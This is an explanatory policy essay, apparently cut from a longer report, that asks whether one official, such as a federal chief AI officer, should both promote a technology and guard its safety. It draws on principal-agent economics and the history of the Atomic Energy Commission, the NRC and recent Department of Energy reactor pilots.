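# Combining promotion and safety duties in one official: evidence from regulators and AI officers

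## Why one official's two duties may conflict

Many governments ask one agency, and sometimes one official, to promote a technology and to protect the public from it. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both jobs for nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974. Until after the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Agencies that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) now have to decide whether one official should both promote its use internally and manage its risks. US federal agencies give both duties to their chief AI officer.

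Suppose the head of AI at a benefits agency has a target of twenty new AI tools for the year, and nineteen are running. The twentieth, which sorts claims, did well in a demonstration, but nobody has checked whether it wrongly flags claimants with unusual work histories. A proper test would take two months and delay the tool until next year, leaving the official to report nineteen tools to a director who expects twenty. Even a diligent, honest official could decide that the test is not worth the delay. If the tool is sound, nobody will notice that the test was skipped, and if it is faulty, complaints will come in slowly and few people will connect them with the decision.

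A promotion duty is a duty to increase the use or growth of a technology or industry, or to speed its adoption. A safety duty is a duty to find, limit or stop harms from the same technology, and it includes the power to delay or refuse the technology. Someone who can only give advice does not have a safety duty in this sense. An agency or official with both duties has a combined mandate.

Combining promotion and safety duties in one person is different from combining them in an agency. In an agency, some staff can work on promotion and others on safety, and only the people at the top have to settle disputes between them. Those disputes tend to leave emails and minutes behind. A single official can settle a conflict between the duties alone, perhaps without noticing it. A combined mandate is also different from being "dual-hatted", which means holding two posts at once, such as chief information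 officer and chief AI officer, whether or not their duties conflict.

### Where the hours go

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard economic model of the problem. It mainly covers pay inside firms, and one of its examples is a schoolteacher whose pay depends on test scores. Critics of such pay feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and teaching writing in favour of whatever the test covered.

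In the model a principal (here, the agency's director) wants an agent (the official) to work on several tasks. The director cannot see effort directly, only a noisy measure of it, x. Pay therefore takes the form

w = αx + β

where β is a fixed wage and α is the reward for each unit of measured performance. With several tasks there is a separate α for each. The official sets the reward against C, the personal cost of the work, and in the simplest version puts effort into each task i up to the point where

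αᵢ = Cᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the burden on the official of doing a little more work on task i. The conflict arises because this burden depends on how much time the official already spends on the other tasks.

In an example with invented numbers, an official divides a 40-hour week between adoption work and risk review. Without incentive pay, the official would spend 20 hours on each. The official dislikes moving away from this even split as much as losing (a − 20)²/10 dollars, where a is the number of adoption hours. If the director pays p dollars for each hour of adoption work and q dollars for each hour of review, the official's best choice is a = 20 + 5(p − q).

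| Reward per adoption hour (p) | Reward per review hour (q) | Adoption hours | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 |

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A director who wants both strong adoption rewards and a full 20 hours of review would choose the bottom row, but that requires a way to measure good review. The director can count completed forms, but a careful review and a careless one may produce the same form, and harms that never happened can't be counted. So q stays at zero, and the director can protect the review hours only by lowering p. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the general point that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks.

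They also work out how large the adoption reward should be when nobody can measure review at all:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − (C₁₂)²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the agency of a little more adoption work, and B₂ is the value of a little more review. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of review that each extra hour of adoption displaces. The denominator shrinks the reward when the measure of adoption is noisy (a large σ²) and the official dislikes risk (a large r). In the 40-hour week, each hour of adoption displaces one hour of review, so the numerator is B₁ − B₂. If the last hour of review is worth as much as the last hour of adoption, the best adoption reward is zero. If review is worth more, the best reward is negative, and the director ought in principle to charge the official for each tool adopted.

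Their first proposition concerns an official who does not care at all how the 40 hours are divided. Any reward for adoption, however small, would lead this official to spend the whole week on it. If adoption without review is worthless to the agency, the best contract is a flat salary, even for an official who does not mind risk. The official then has no reason to favor either task and may as well follow the director's instructions about the split. This assumes that people will work a normal week without a bonus, which seems safe enough for most civil servants.

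Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, gives a reason to think the model is relevant to government even though few civil servants earn a bonus per tool. Officials care about promotion and later jobs, which depend on the results their superiors look at. Once superiors judge talent by one task, they learn little from results on the other, so the official has good reason to neglect it. In one of Tirole's examples, an official of low ability fails at both tasks regardless of effort. A single success is therefore enough to prove ability, and it is safer to put all the effort into one task. In another example, a balanced split is possible but unstable, because an official who slightly prefers one task will put all the effort into it.

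The official may favour either duty, depending on which one superiors look at. In an ordinary year, superiors can count new tools more easily than they can assess risk, so the official may favour adoption. After a scandal, superiors may look only at risk, and the official will then do the minimum on adoption.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider how to divide many small tasks between two equally able agents. In their model, it is never best to make both agents responsible for the same task, and the easily measured tasks should go in one job and the hard-to-measure ones in the other. If an agency can employ two people, its director can therefore reward the adoption official strongly without causing review to be neglected, because a different official handles review, on pay that depends less on measured results. This is the main theoretical argument for giving the duties to different people.

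The argument depends on the two tasks competing, and they may not. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and rewarding adoption also increases review. For example, an official who installs tools may learn about their faults while doing so. Much of the disagreement over combined mandates is about how far adoption and review compete for attention and how far each helps the other, which is a factual question about particular jobs.

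### Who looks for the evidence against

Even an official with plenty of time might search harder for reasons to release a tool than for reasons to withdraw it. Tirole's paper also sketches a model of this, from joint work with the economist Mathias Dewatripont. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives the full treatment.

The director has three options: release the claims-sorting tool across the agency, withdraw it, or continue a small pilot. There may be evidence for release, for withdrawal, or for both. If only one kind turns up, the director acts on it. If both turn up, they cancel out and the pilot continues, just as it would if neither had. The crucial assumption is that the director can tie rewards to the decision but not to the evidence, because good evidence is hard to specify in advance.

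Suppose each search takes $1,200 worth of the official's effort and succeeds 60% of the time, and that the official earns $5,000 if the director releases or withdraws the tool.

- With one search, the official earns the reward 60% of the time. That is worth 3,000 on average, less 1,200 for the effort, which leaves 1,800.
- With both searches, exactly one kind of evidence turns up 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). That is worth 2,400, less 2,400 for the effort, which leaves nothing.

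The second search takes effort and makes the reward less likely, since it may turn up evidence that cancels what the first found. A larger reward does not help, because the person can still expect 60% of it from one search and only 48% from two. Tirole shows that whenever a search succeeds more than half the time, no set of rewards for the three decisions will get one person to search both sides.

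The damage in this example is large. An official who looks only for evidence in favour gets the tool released in 60% of cases. In 36% of all cases, the release goes ahead even though a second search would have found evidence against it. In another 24%, the official finds nothing in favour and the pilot continues, even though there was evidence for withdrawing the tool.

The director could instead hire two people, paying one 5,000 dollars only for a release and the other 5,000 dollars only for a withdrawal. Each is paid when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time. The expected payment is therefore 1,200 dollars, which just covers the cost of a search. A reward slightly above 5,000 dollars gets both to search, so the director hears both sides even though neither advocate is impartial. In general, the break-even reward is K/[x(1 − x)], where K is the cost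 of a search and x is its chance of success.

This argument assumes that the director cannot pay for evidence directly. If the director could recognise a good test report and pay 2,000 dollars for each piece of evidence, one person would be willing to search for evidence on both sides. The case for opposed advocates is therefore weaker in an agency whose leaders can judge technical work, though it may not disappear. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the same line of research, allows contracts that reward information as well as decisions, and in its model partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones.

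Advocates also hide evidence. The one arguing for release may find a fault while testing and has no reason to mention it. Tirole notes that this can lead to excessive caution about any change, because one side conceals what would hurt its cause, the other finds nothing, and the pilot goes on too long. A single official who has found a case for the tool and a case against it also has a motive to hide evidence, and may leave out one case to show that they got something done. More recent theory is somewhat reassuring about selective advocates. In an example in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), two advocates who want opposite decisions choose what to show from a population of findings whose true average is 5. With equal opportunities to speak, they disclose unequal amounts, but the decision still settles at 5.

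The order of the searches also matters. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) extends the model to two periods. If both advocates work at once and one finds evidence early, the other will give up unless the director also pays for leaving things as they are, which sometimes means paying people who did nothing. If the promoter goes first and the checker second, the director can set the checker's reward after seeing the promoter's case. With the numbers above, the checker would earn 2,000 dollars for stopping a release that the promoter had argued for. Searching in turn is cheaper, but it takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

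A promoter may even benefit from a reviewer who is not sympathetic to the proposal. *The Perils of Friendly Oversight* (Gerardi, Grillo and Monzón, 2022) presents a model in which a reviewer who favours a proposal can make its approval less likely. Scrutiny is supposed to push proponents to improve their proposals, and a sympathetic reviewer may push less. The result holds only where proponents respond easily to incentives and the alternative to the proposal is not too attractive.

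### What combining the duties gains

These models leave out most of the advantages of a combined office. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) reviews the research on how governments organise regulators and concludes that every arrangement has drawbacks. Separate units duplicate work, fight over jurisdiction and fail to share information.

After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had neglected bank supervision because monetary policy came first. Ben Bernanke, then its chair, told a House committee in March 2010 that each job improved the other. He said that central banking gave the Fed expertise that its bank examiners could use, and that supervising banks of all sizes helped it to act as a central bank. Congress let the Fed keep its supervisory role.

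Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* distinguishes goals from tasks. Two goals can conflict even when the work for one helps with the other. For example, rapid adoption of AI conflicts with caution about it, but both depend on knowing which tools an agency runs, what data they use and how staff actually work with them. If the adoption team keeps that knowledge to itself, the risk team has to gather it again, probably less well. Carrigan finds that regulators with other missions generally perform worse than other agencies, but that keeping conflicting goals together can still be better than dividing them.

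An official with both duties also has to weigh the harm that delay causes. An official with only a safety duty is blamed for a harmful tool but not for a useful one that arrives two years late, although claimants who wait longer for their money are harmed too. Tirole describes a close parallel in public spending, where a finance ministry that cares only about money can be too tough and cancel half-built projects that are worth finishing. He suggests making the ministry partly answerable for consumer prices as well, which amounts to broadening its mandate.

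Splitting the two duties between offices can also cause friction. A study of the US State Department, cited by Carrigan and Poole, found resentment between groups of staff whom the department assessed under different personnel systems. Two offices that must agree before acting can also block each other for months, whereas one official can decide the same day. Some researchers defend some duplication because a second office can catch what the first one misses. But duplication costs money, and a small agency may not have enough people who understand AI to staff even one office.

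### Degrees of separation

One official can hold both the promotion and safety duties, or the duties can be separated. Internal separation gives them to different people or offices within one organisation. External separation gives them to different organisations with their own heads and budgets. Many intermediate arrangements are possible. Most of the examples below come from Carrigan.

| Arrangement | Example |
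|---|---|
| One official holds both duties | The chief AI officer in US federal agencies |
| A senior post speaks for safety inside the agency | The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, a post Congress created in 2010 |
| Separate divisions report to the same agency head | Tax collection and drilling oversight in the US offshore regulator before 2010 |
| A body with its own head and budget sits inside a larger one | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress placed within the Federal Reserve in 2010 |
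| Separate agencies answer to one department | The bureaus that replaced the offshore regulator |
| The regulator moves to another ministry | Japan's nuclear regulator after Fukushima |
| Fully separate agencies | The bodies that replaced the Atomic Energy Commission |

A government can also add an outside reviewer at almost any of these steps. Under the US Endangered Species Act, an agency whose plans might harm an endangered species must first consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, which gives an opinion. The agency keeps its own mandate, while the Service checks for one kind of harm.

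Organisation charts are an unreliable guide to how separate two offices are. Carrigan and Poole point out that different buildings, professional training and incompatible computer systems can divide staff who share a boss. Conversely, if the head of AI risk reports to the head of AI adoption, who writes their appraisal and sets their budget, the two officials in practice share one set of rewards. Both of the models above depend on the rewards being different, so hiring a second official would change very little if both were judged by the number of tools adopted.

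### Telling structure apart from other causes

When a regulator with a combined mandate fails, the mandate may be the cause, but there are other possible causes. One is regulatory capture, a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it oversees, which can happen with or without a promotion duty. Another is lack of money. Carrigan and Poole cite scholars who argue that Congress and successive presidents gave the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, too little money to do its job. A third is political pressure. In 1981 President Reagan appointed Michael Connolly, who favoured industry, as general counsel of the commission that enforces US employment discrimination law. The commission's legal duties did not change, but its litigation fell almost at once and rose again just as abruptly when he left.

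The multitask problem can also lead an agency to neglect a hard-to-measure task when both of its tasks are protective. The US workplace safety agency has long written more rules about accidents than about slow damage to health, because accidents are easier to identify. Agencies with the same structure can behave differently, too. Carrigan and Poole describe Sharon Gilad's comparison of the British and Israeli bank supervisors before the 2008 crisis. Each had to keep banks sound and protect their customers, and each came under heavy pressure to favour customers. The British regulator, which wanted to be a world leader in regulation, favoured customers and neglected soundness. The Israeli regulator saw itself as a guardian of soundness and resisted the pressure. Neither mission was promotion, so the case is weak evidence about promotion itself, but it shows that an organisation's view of its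 purpose can strongly affect how it handles two missions.

Records can sometimes show which explanation is right, because each implies a different pattern. If combining the duties causes the harm, safety work should shrink when adoption targets rise, even if staff and budget stay the same, and recover when someone else takes over the target. Capture should follow contact with industry, such as lobbying and job moves, and should be just as common in regulators that have no promotion duty. If the cause is a lack of money, promotion work should suffer too, and more money should help without any reorganisation. Political pressure should change with appointments, as it did in 1981. Records of individual decisions are better evidence than any of these patterns, because they can show who asked for a delay, who refused it, and what reason they gave. If the promotion staff had no part in safety decisions,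 the combined mandate can have caused harm only through the few people in charge of both promotion and safety.

It is hard to tell whether splitting an agency improved it by comparing its record before and after. Governments usually split agencies after disasters, when they also tend to bring in new leaders and more money, and while the press is watching. Almost any regulator would improve under those conditions. A fairer comparison would use an agency that got the money and attention but kept both duties, or splits that governments made in years without a disaster, but there are few of either. Budget cuts and conflicting duties can also contribute to the same accident. A cut forces an official to drop some work, and the official may choose what to drop in order to meet an adoption target. Finding a budget cut before an accident therefore doesn't rule out the dual mandate as a cause.

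## The Atomic Energy Commission and its successors

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, mostly for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the monopoly and left the AEC with three jobs: continuing to make weapons, encouraging private companies to use nuclear power, and protecting the public from the hazards of commercial reactors. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, Walker (2000), the official historian of the agency that later took over the safety work, calls these jobs "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

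US officials promoted civilian nuclear power because they feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would get ahead in reactors, and because they wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses. The country did not urgently need the electricity. Private utilities were more hesitant, because nuclear power would cost more than coal for years and nobody could rule out a bad accident. The AEC therefore offered them research help and seven years' free use of government fuel, and tried to write safety rules that would not put them off. Willard Libby, one of its commissioners, said in 1955 that the great hazard was "unnecessary regulation", which might end the technology before it got started. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, added to the pressure by threatening to make the agency build reactors itself if companies were too slow.

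### The Fermi permit

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, later known as Fermi 1, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, and engineers had much less experience with breeders than with water-cooled reactors. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the AEC that too little was known to be confident the reactor could run safely at that site. The AEC's own regulatory staff was more optimistic because the applicants had agreed to run tests to address the panel's questions.

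The commissioners granted the permit that August by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, said that they would not ordinarily issue a permit until they were satisfied about safety, but that waiting "might delay a very important program". The chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told a congressional committee that he would attend the ground-breaking. The AEC also withheld the panel's report from the Joint Committee and Michigan's governor (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025), though according to Walker it offered the committee a copy on the condition that the report stay confidential.

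The Fermi permit is probably the clearest evidence that the AEC's promotion duty weakened a safety decision. A commissioner in the majority gave the needs of the reactor programme as his reason for not waiting. Capture or a lack of staff would not explain his reason, although pressure from the Joint Committee may have contributed. The practical effect is less clear, because the permit was conditional and the company still had to answer the panel's questions before operating the plant. After the reactor reached full power, a fault in its cooling system melted 2 of its 103 fuel assemblies, but no radiation escaped, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history of nuclear regulatory reform that favours expanding nuclear power.

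After the Fermi dispute, the Joint Committee's staff considered whether to split the promotion and regulation of nuclear power between separate agencies. They advised against a split for the time being, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. In 1957 Congress instead strengthened the outside reviewers. It established the expert panel in law, made its reports on licensing cases public, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because they were attached to a bill it badly wanted, which provided accident insurance for reactor owners.

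### A regulator inside the AEC

In 1961 the AEC moved its regulatory staff from the general manager, who ran the development programmes, to a new director of regulation, who reported directly to the five commissioners. This internal separation meant that the people who reviewed reactors no longer worked for the people who developed them, but the commissioners were still responsible for both promotion and safety and still settled the hard cases.

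They also had much more development work than safety work. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the report on the bill that eventually split the agency, explained that the AEC needed a director of regulation because development took up so much of the commissioners' time. It also compared the budgets:

| Fiscal year | Civilian reactor development and regulation ($ million) | Regulation alone ($ million) | Regulation's share |
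|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 239 | 9 | 3.8% |
| 1971 | 232 | 16 | 6.9% |
| 1973 | 335 | 45 | 13.4% |
| 1975 (proposed) | 506 | 68 | 13.4% |

These shares are weak evidence on their own, since developing a reactor costs far more than reviewing one. The regulators' workload is better evidence that they had too few people. Walker reports that between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. Longstreth and colleagues put the 1970 figure at 37 months. But a separate regulator could have been just as short of staff when utilities suddenly began ordering dozens of reactors.

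A general lack of money is a weaker explanation for how the AEC handled safety research. Until 1973, the division that developed reactors also controlled the research into their safety. The most urgent question concerned emergency cooling. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, an emergency system had to flood the reactor core before the fuel melted. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that if this system failed in one of the new, larger reactors, the containment building might not hold in the radioactivity. The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho to study such accidents, but it kept falling behind schedule, partly because of weak management and a design change. The AEC also took money from this project and other safety research to spend on the breeder, over the objections of the expert panel and the regulatory staff.

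The AEC cut safety research to help pay for the breeder reactor, which it treated as a priority, so a shortage of money alone does not explain the cuts. A regulator with its own research budget could not have moved money this way. Political pressure also contributed, because the Joint Committee wanted the breeder as much as the AEC did.

The AEC was also reluctant to publish alarming results. In 1957 it published a Brookhaven National Laboratory study estimating that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. In 1964 and 1965 the laboratory reworked the estimate for larger reactors and got worse results, but the AEC did not release the papers until 1973. Caution was defensible, since the calculation assumed that the safeguards failed and could not reliably estimate how likely that was. But the AEC was also trying to promote nuclear power to the public, which gave it a second reason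 to withhold the results.

### Emergency cooling and Calvert Cliffs

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected the emergency supply. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break. The tests cast doubt on the methods that the AEC used to predict what would happen in an accident. They did not show that the emergency systems in power plants would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

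Walker writes that the AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and even withheld information about them from the Joint Committee. The results were awkward for the AEC because utilities wanted faster licences and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. In June 1971 the AEC published interim rules for emergency cooling, which it had decided to do before its own task force finished studying the problem.

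The interim rules did not end the argument, so the AEC held public hearings, which began in early 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half. Engineers from the AEC's laboratories and some of its regulatory staff testified that they doubted the interim rules. The final rules included changes that Walker calls "small but important". The hearings suggest that internal separation had partly worked, because the AEC had specialists who recognised the problem and were willing to say so. But these specialists could not stop the commissioners from rushing out rules before the evidence was ready.

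The Calvert Cliffs case concerned a law that took effect in 1970 and required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC proposed to rely on other agencies' assessments and to have its licensing boards consider environmental questions only if someone raised them. Environmentalists sued over two reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's interpretation of the law "makes a mockery of the Act".

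The AEC had several reasons for reading the law narrowly. Its officials believed that nuclear plants were cleaner than coal plants, and its regulatory staff was already overwhelmed. Walker thinks the main reason was fear of licensing delays. That fear seems to reflect the AEC's promotion duty, although an overloaded regulator with only a safety duty might also have tried to avoid the extra reviews. The ruling did cause delays, which Longstreth and colleagues estimate at about two years for the licensing decisions then before the AEC.

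Other parts of the record favour the AEC. In June 1971 it proposed cutting the radiation that plants could release by a factor of about 100, despite protests from industry. Walker also credits the regulatory staff with demanding high standards for plant design and construction, often against the industry's wishes.

New leadership also changed the AEC, though its legal duties stayed the same. James Schlesinger became chairman in the summer of 1971 and persuaded his colleagues not to appeal the Calvert Cliffs ruling. That October he told an industry audience that the AEC would no longer "fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles" and would act mainly as a referee. Many environmentalists welcomed the speech, but the disputes over emergency cooling and nuclear waste continued. A later chairman could have returned to the old approach, since the 1954 Act still required the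 AEC to promote the industry.

### Why Congress split the AEC

By the early 1970s, critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, supporters of nuclear power had also come to agree that one agency should promote it and another should regulate it. But safety was only one reason for the split. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the official history by the historians of the two successor agencies, gives the first detailed account of how the law that split the AEC passed. In the Department of Energy's announcement of the book (2025), Boyle said that "various factors" lay behind the AEC's abolition and that today's search for secure energy grew out of the same debates.

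Energy supply was the most pressing of these factors. In June 1973 Nixon proposed a new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) to work on every source of energy, and a separate commission to license nuclear plants. After the Arab oil embargo that autumn, he asked Congress to act on these plans quickly so that the country could become self-sufficient in energy. ERDA needed the AEC's laboratories and scientists, and the Senate committee expected 5,988 of ERDA's 7,107 permanent staff to come from the AEC. Once the AEC's developers moved to ERDA, its nuclear regulators would need a new agency too. The Senate committee listed the separation of promotion from regulation as an "additional purpose" of the bill.

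Some supporters of the split hoped that it would speed up nuclear power. Walker writes that Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants and presumably do it faster. Others wanted less federal research money to go to nuclear power. The pro-nuclear website Atomic Insights quotes a 1984 book by James Everett Katz that describes four groups with an interest in the new law. Nuclear supporters wanted more nuclear development, energy planners wanted central coordination, opponents of nuclear power wanted a separate safety agency, and backers of coal, oil and solar power wanted help for their own technologies. In Katz's account, the split looks more like a bargain among these groups than a judgment on the AEC's safety record.

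The administration's bill would have changed little for the regulators. It would have renamed the AEC, kept its regulatory division intact, and left safety research to ERDA and outside contractors. The Senate committee thought the regulator needed its own research staff for the separation to be complete, so it added a research office. It also found that protection against the theft of bomb-grade material had received less attention than reactor safety. Removing the promotion duty would not have fixed that conflict between two safety duties, so the committee gave security its own director.

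President Ford signed the law in October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and ERDA began work the following January, with about 1,970 former AEC employees at the NRC and 6,320 at ERDA. ERDA became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. A later treaty on nuclear safety made some separation of this kind an international requirement.

The Senate committee put the AEC's regulatory operating budget at $54 million for fiscal 1974 and expected the NRC to have $125 million the next year, including $53 million for safety research. Nuclear regulation was therefore separated from promotion and gained a large research programme at almost the same time. If regulation improved after 1975, the research money could be as much of a cause as the split.

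### The NRC after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. Longstreth and colleagues recount that the Kemeny commission criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety. It also found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top".

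The Kemeny Commission's finding counts against the idea that separating agencies is enough. The NRC had been independent for four years and its commissioners had no duty to promote nuclear power, but officials lower down still held the old attitude. Many of them had come from the AEC and were doing similar work. They may have kept habits learned under the combined mandate, which would mean separation works slowly. Or they may have sympathised with nuclear power because they were nuclear engineers who dealt with the industry every day, in which case separation might never have changed their views. The finding fits both explanations.

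The NRC changed much more after the accident, although its basic duties stayed the same. It stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980, tightened operator training and began stationing two inspectors at every plant. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. An agency with a duty to promote nuclear power might have resisted such a long halt in licensing, so the split could have made these reforms easier. But the accident would have pushed any regulator in the same direction.

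Independence from a promotion agency did not protect the NRC from political pressure either. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it based its rules more on measured risk. Some of the industry's complaints were reasonable. The NRC's own inspector general found that strict enforcement had directed attention to matters with little bearing on safety. Others thought the NRC was too lenient, and in 1997 Congress's auditors faulted it for tolerating declining performance at some plants. In 2000 the NRC became more flexible, without taking on a promotion duty, by introducing a system that grades problems by their importance for safety. Both the industry and the former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC, praised the new system.

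### The cost of delay

Many supporters of nuclear power think the split went too far. Atomic Insights argues that the NRC could consider only the hazards of nuclear power and radiation, not the risk of too little energy or the chance that blocking a reactor would lead a utility to burn coal instead. Longstreth and colleagues conclude that nuclear power is far safer than coal, counting both accidents and air pollution. If a coal plant runs while a reactor waits for approval, the delay can cause deaths that a regulator counting only nuclear accidents will overlook.

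Licensing did become very slow. The first reactor at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence (1970 to 1976), and the second took thirteen (1974 to 1987). But it is hard to know how much of the difference was due to the NRC's narrower duty. Licensing times had already risen sharply under the AEC, which also had a duty to promote nuclear power. Construction costs began to rise steeply in the 1970s, and orders for new reactors slowed even before Three Mile Island.

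The later history is mixed too. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 new reactors, and the NRC had expanded its staff by about a third to handle the work. A recession, cheap natural gas and the Fukushima accident then ended most of the plans. The Vogtle plant in Georgia did get built, under a new type of licence that covered both construction and operation, a reform partly intended to make building easier. But the reactor design was new, and construction revealed about 180 small changes it needed, each of which had to go through the NRC's licence amendment process.

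The critics are right that a safety regulator can ignore the harm that delay causes. But Congress could correct this by telling the regulator to consider a reactor's benefits, without also making it responsible for the industry's growth.

### The changes since 2024

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to update its mission so that it would not "unnecessarily limit" the safe use of nuclear energy. This is not a duty to promote nuclear energy, because a regulator can avoid unnecessary limits without trying to make the industry grow. The mission statement the NRC adopted in January 2025 goes somewhat further toward promotion. It says the NRC protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, and "enabling" could mean anything from answering applicants promptly to helping them succeed.

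President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 comes much closer to imposing a promotion duty. In it, Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development", and the order's stated aims include raising US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The order required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, set licensing deadlines and cut staff outside reactor licensing. It also reduced the role of the expert panel that had objected to the Fermi permit. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

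The deadlines could create the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. Anyone can see whether the NRC issued a licence on time, but it is much harder to judge how carefully its staff reviewed the design. The order enforces the deadlines by capping the fees the NRC can charge, so a late review may cost the agency money. A reviewer who finds a difficult problem near the deadline will have a reason not to pursue it, even with no formal duty to promote anything.

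The president has also increased his control over the agency. He fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, and an earlier order required the NRC to submit its rules to the White House for review. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who supports nuclear power, warned that the administration's actions could undermine public support for it. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, said that Order 14300 complements the ADVANCE Act by setting clear deadlines. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the agency's autonomy in *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026), while arguing that rising demand for power required faster licensing.

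The NRC has become faster at reviews. It finished its technical review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule and 11% under budget. Longstreth and colleagues also cite early figures showing that reviews of power increases at existing reactors now take about 40% less time. Rita Baranwal, the chief nuclear officer of the reactor developer Radiant, said in 2026 that working with the NRC "feels like a partnership". Either better organisation or less thorough reviews could produce all of this, and the figures on speed don't show which.

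In July, the NRC issued a 553-page proposal for more rule changes (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The NRC also wants to replace the rule that plants must keep radiation doses as low as they reasonably can with a more graded approach to doses below the legal limits. Longstreth and colleagues support many of the reforms, but they warn against attempting so many at once and argue that the NRC must remain visibly independent.

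### Reactors approved by the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy now has both promotion and safety duties for some reactors, much as the AEC did. In August 2025 it chose 11 advanced reactor projects for a pilot programme, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). The aim was for at least three reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The department backed this deadline and also authorised the reactors.

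The programme beat its target. The Department of Energy announced that a reactor built by Antares at Idaho National Laboratory was the first to reach criticality. Aalo Atomics became the fourth company to do so on 4 July (World Nuclear News, *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline*, 2026). In August Oklo's reactor in Texas became the fifth to reach criticality and the first on private land (Patel, *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*, 2026). The department had earlier loosened its own radiation rules and exempted such projects from detailed environmental reviews.

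The pilot programme differs from the 1950s in important ways. Its reactors are small test reactors, and the department described both the Antares and Aalo tests as "zero-power" demonstrations, so an accident would probably do much less damage than one at a full-sized power plant. The department and its predecessors have also long approved their own research reactors. But many of the companies in the programme are start-ups that want to sell reactors commercially. Longstreth and colleagues point out that a start-up facing bankruptcy has a reason to take larger risks to complete a demonstration. A department that wants the demonstration finished by a public deadline is poorly placed to restrain such a company.

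In 1974 the Senate committee wanted the safety regulator to license certain government demonstration reactors that were leading to commercial use. It thought this would give the regulator early experience of new designs and speed up their later licensing. Under current NRC policy, its staff can observe parts of the department's approval process if the developer agrees, but the department makes the decision.

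The NRC still decides whether companies can build and operate commercial reactors. In September 2026 the US approved its first construction permit for a small modular reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee (Rowe, 2026, *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit*). In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants use test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Department of Energy or the Pentagon. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet all the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the test and commercial reactors that could affect safety.

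The US has therefore recombined promotion and safety for the pilot reactors, but only partly for commercial ones. The NRC is still a separate agency that can refuse a licence, although it is now under a presidential order to help the industry grow. Using the department's test data is sensible, because repeating good experiments would waste time and money. The greater risk is that NRC reviewers working to a deadline will accept the department's safety judgements along with its data.

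## The Federal Aviation Administration before and after 1996

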